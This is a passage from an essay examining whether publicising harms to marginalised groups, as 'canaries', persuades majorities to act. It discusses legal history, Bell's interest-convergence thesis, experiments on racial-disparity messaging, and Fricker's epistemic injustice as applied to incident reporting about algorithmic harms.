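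McSloy (2003), in *Canary*, took this further. A corporate lawyer and former general counsel of the Oneida Indian Nation of New York, he pointed out that Cohen, though sympathetic, saw the canary from the miner's point of view, while the canary would ask how it came to be in the mine. In McSloy's history of Indian law, other people keep using tribes to settle their own disputes. In 1831 the Cherokee Nation challenged Georgia's power over its territory in the Supreme Court and lost. A year later the Court upheld Cherokee sovereignty in a case about a Vermonter whom Georgia had imprisoned, to which no Cherokee was a party.

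In 1883 the Bureau of Indian Affairs paid the legal bills of Crow Dog, an Indian who had killed a chief, because it wanted the Supreme Court to rule that federal law did not cover the crime. The Court did so, and the public was outraged. Congress then gave the federal government the criminal jurisdiction the bureau had sought, so a harm to Indians became the argument for controlling them more tightly.

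McSloy advised tribes to keep out of the Supreme Court and negotiate instead, arguing that the canary survives best if it stays "out of the mine". Tribes with water rights or a casino have something to bargain with, but prisoners and benefit claimants mostly don't, and they can't leave. His warning about test cases is still relevant to them, because an incident that attracts national attention may help the campaigners who publicise it more than the person it happened to.

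### Help that depends on other people's interests

Derrick Bell, a law professor who had worked on school desegregation cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, offered a reason to expect this. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), he argued that the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954 because the interests of Black and white Americans had briefly converged, partly because segregation was embarrassing the United States abroad during the Cold War. More broadly, he argued that Black people get racial justice only when it also serves white people's interests. By 1980 Bell thought the interests were diverging again, which made integration less feasible. In 1974 the Court had ruled that judges generally could not make suburban school districts help desegregate a city's schools unless those districts had done something wrong.

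If Bell was right, it makes sense to tell the majority that they are next, because this shows them an interest they share with the victims. But they will probably stop helping once they no longer share that interest. Australia's controls on welfare spending fit this pattern well, since they continued after voters stopped fearing that pensioners would be next.

The law professor Aziz Huq has asked what counted as an "interest" for Bell. If wanting to live in a fair country counts, then any reform that white people support is in their interests, and no event could contradict the thesis. A narrower definition, limited to things like money, safety and national prestige, would make the thesis testable, but some reforms probably had supporters with little to gain by that definition.

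### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is that a warning adds a reason to act without removing the original one. Under the rule, an incident's priority cannot fall below the level its present harm warrants. Any additional priority comes from the people who would be harmed later, whose claims also count. Similarly, a doctor can treat an infectious patient before an equally sick one who isn't infectious without thinking the second patient's life is worth less.

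This answers the charge of disrespect, but the second patient still has to wait. If infectious patients keep arriving, the doctor may never treat him. A regulator could avoid this by reserving part of its staff, perhaps half, for the incidents with the greatest present harm, whether or not they are likely to spread. Or it could give extra weight to harm suffered by people with few resources, since a poor family can lose its home after a week without income. If each unit of present harm counted as four units of later harm, A would have a priority of 300,000 and B 290,000, so A would come first.

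Guinier and Torres instead reply that the canary's distress should prompt action that improves the air for both the canary and the miners. For example, if the hospital software that underrated sick Black patients predicted illness instead of cost, it should also help white patients who had spent little on care.

Their reply works best for shared defects. When a tool is spreading, the majority can often protect themselves without improving anything for the first group. Even in the mines, as Guinier and Torres describe the practice, a canary's distress was a signal for the miners to leave. British voters' response to identity cards was closer to leaving the mine than to cleaning its air.

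Cohen made the canary famous, but he did not think its warning was the only reason to help, or even the best one. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on self-interest. His 1949 essay ended, according to Indian Country Today, by saying that people who defend civil liberties only for their own side believe in their side and not in civil liberties. He thought that people who would never be Indians but fought for Indian self-government were fighting for the integrity of their own souls.

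Campaigners might accept all this and still say "You're next" because they believe people respond to warnings but not to appeals to conscience.

### Prisoners' faces and a petition

The early warning argument depends on someone heeding the warning, but some experiments suggest that hearing about harm to others can make people less willing to act.

In 2012 the psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt had a white researcher show 62 white voters at a train station in the San Francisco Bay Area a 40-second video of 80 prisoners' mug shots (*Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, 2014). For some viewers, 25% of the prisoners were Black, roughly the share in California's prisons. For others it was 45%, roughly the share among people sentenced under the state's "three strikes" law. That law could put someone in prison for life for a third offence as minor as shoplifting.

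The viewers could then sign a real petition to soften the law. Of those who had seen fewer Black prisoners, 52% signed, compared with 27% of those who had seen more. Both groups thought the law was too harsh, and to about the same degree.

In a second experiment, 164 white New Yorkers answered questions online about stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Among those who read that about 40% of the state's prisoners were Black, 33% said they would have signed a petition to end the practice, compared with 12% of those who read that the figure was about 60%. Those who read the higher figure were also more worried about crime, which seemed to explain part of the difference.

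The train station result is fragile. The percentages correspond to 15 signatures out of 29 and 9 out of 33, and one more signature in the second group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. California's voters approved the change to the law that November by more than two to one.

Later studies found no consistent effect. *Structurally unjust* (2024) reports three online experiments with white Americans. In one, 241 people read that prisoners were either 40% or 60% Black, and the figure made no difference to their support for three-strikes laws. In another, with 245 people, those shown the racial make-up of prisons supported the laws more than those given no information about race. In the largest, with 873 people, those shown the racial make-up were less supportive of harsh policies in general. Only this last experiment also included the fact that Black Americans were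 13% of the population, which may have made the prison figure look more like unfairness and less like a fact about crime. But the policy questions had changed too, so the cause is uncertain.

A similar, older result also failed to replicate. In 2007 Peffley and Hurwitz found that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it fell disproportionately on Black people. Butler, Nyhan and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting white backlash*, found no such reaction in two studies, one of which repeated the original experiment exactly with nearly three times as many people. They note that attitudes may have changed since the original experiment.

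### Covid and "regular folks"

Prisons are an awkward test of the canary argument because many voters feel threatened by prisoners. Covid is a better test, since the virus could spread from the people it hit hardest to everyone else.

In May 2020, Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to the governor's stay-at-home order. The governor's side said that cases in one county had risen by 1,200% in two weeks, and the chief justice replied that the increase came from a meatpacking plant, not from "just regular folks". The plant's workers were mostly people of colour. *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions* (Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues, 2022) opens with this exchange.

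That autumn the team gave 1,505 white Americans one of three articles. One described Covid infections in the general population. Another said ethnic minorities were suffering a disproportionate share of infections and deaths. The third added that long-standing inequalities, such as poorer access to health care, had contributed to the gap. Average support for precautions such as masks and limits on crowds was 4.29 out of 5 after the general article, 4.15 after the one about the gap, and 4.05 after the one that also explained it. People who read the explanation were also less afraid of the virus and slightly less concerned about those most vulnerable to it than people who read the general article.

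These differences are small, but the explanation's effect matters. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the explanation as a sign that the gap was permanent, and so unlikely to shift towards white people. If so, they learned the opposite of the warning "You're next". An account of how badly and for how long a group has suffered can lead outsiders to think the harm will stay within that group.

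Averages can hide opposite reactions. *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19* (Stephens-Dougan, 2022) reports a May 2020 experiment with a nationally representative sample of 591 white Americans. Telling some of them about Black people's higher death rates had no overall effect. But among the 26% who had rated Black people as lazier or less intelligent than white people, the share who thought wearing a mask was unimportant was 46% without the information and 75% with it. Among everyone else, the figures were 41% and 37%, too close to count as a change, and those who had the information were less likely to see stay-at-home orders as a threat to their rights. The 26% is only about 150 people, split between two conditions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

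Allison Harell and Evan Lieberman found a similar split. According to MIT's *Study reveals mixed reactions about Covid-19 health disparities*, white people who felt close to Black Americans wanted the government to do more after learning about the death rates. Those who felt less warmly toward Black Americans wanted it to do less, and were more likely to think the problem did not affect them.

Other messages have had no measurable effect on white audiences. In *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?*, Fox, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed some of 1,353 New York State residents an article that attributed the disparities to racism and supported vaccine outreach to minorities. It did not change white, Black or Hispanic readers' own plans to get vaccinated. *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens,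 2025) reports a 2023 experiment that tested longer arguments for relying less on police and prisons with 2,320 Los Angeles County voters. An argument about both race and class increased support among some Black and Latino voters, but no version significantly changed white voters' views. However, Brock-Petroshius and Gilens cite a large experiment by Christiani and colleagues in which white Americans became more supportive of racial equity policies after reading why Black people had trouble getting vaccinated. That result conflicts with what Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues found when they offered an explanation.

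So a backlash is possible but not certain, and publicising a disparity alone rarely wins over white audiences. But these experiments told people only that others were suffering more. None tested Dorothy's warning that Eubanks would be next. A proper test would give one group an account of harm to benefit claimants, another the same account plus evidence that the tool was about to be used on the participants themselves, and a third neither.

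The Australian election suggests that the direct version can work, but that warning was about something nobody had firmly planned. Campaigners who know that people respond more to fear for themselves than to sympathy for others have a reason to exaggerate the chance that a harm will spread. If they do, a regulator using the ranking rule would be relying on their exaggerations.

### Witnesses whom nobody believes

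A warning can also fail because people don't believe the person who gives it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines *testimonial injustice* as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite good evidence that he is telling the truth.

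Jesus Gutierrez, the citizen whom immigration agents stopped in Chicago, may be a real case. He says he told the agents he was American, and they accepted it only after an app confirmed it. If they doubted him because he looked Latino, that was testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. If they trusted the app over anyone's word, the fault was different and could also affect people who face no prejudice.

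Fricker also describes *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people can't make sense of what is happening to them, or explain it to others, because society doesn't yet have the concept they need. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and the state turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" came into use after Wood and other women compared their experiences. A teenager who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may be in a similar position. Tammy Dobbs's problem in Arkansas was simpler. She had the concepts to understand a faulty formula, but nobody had told her that one was setting her hours of care.

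Disbelief affects the ranking as well as the victims. If investigators believe only one in five of the people harmed in A, they will count its present harm as 10,000 instead of 50,000, and the chance of spread above which B ranks first will fall from 28% to 20%. Disbelief also shortens the lead time, since staff won't look for signs of spread until they accept that the harm exists.

Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice when prejudice may be lowering their trust in someone and to correct for it. An incident scheme can build some of that into its procedures. An AI scheme could open a file based on a claimant's word and check the details afterwards, as Britain's Yellow Card scheme does for medicines.

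Fricker also borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a source of information. A tree stump is a source of information, because someone can work out the tree's age by counting the rings. An informant knows something and chooses to tell it. Fricker argues that testimonial injustice reduces people from informants to mere sources. Comparing victims to canaries does the same, because a canary can warn people only by collapsing. Dorothy understood what the benefit card recorded and who looked at the records, and she concluded for herself where such surveillance was heading. An investigator who had only counted women like her as cases would have missed what she knew.
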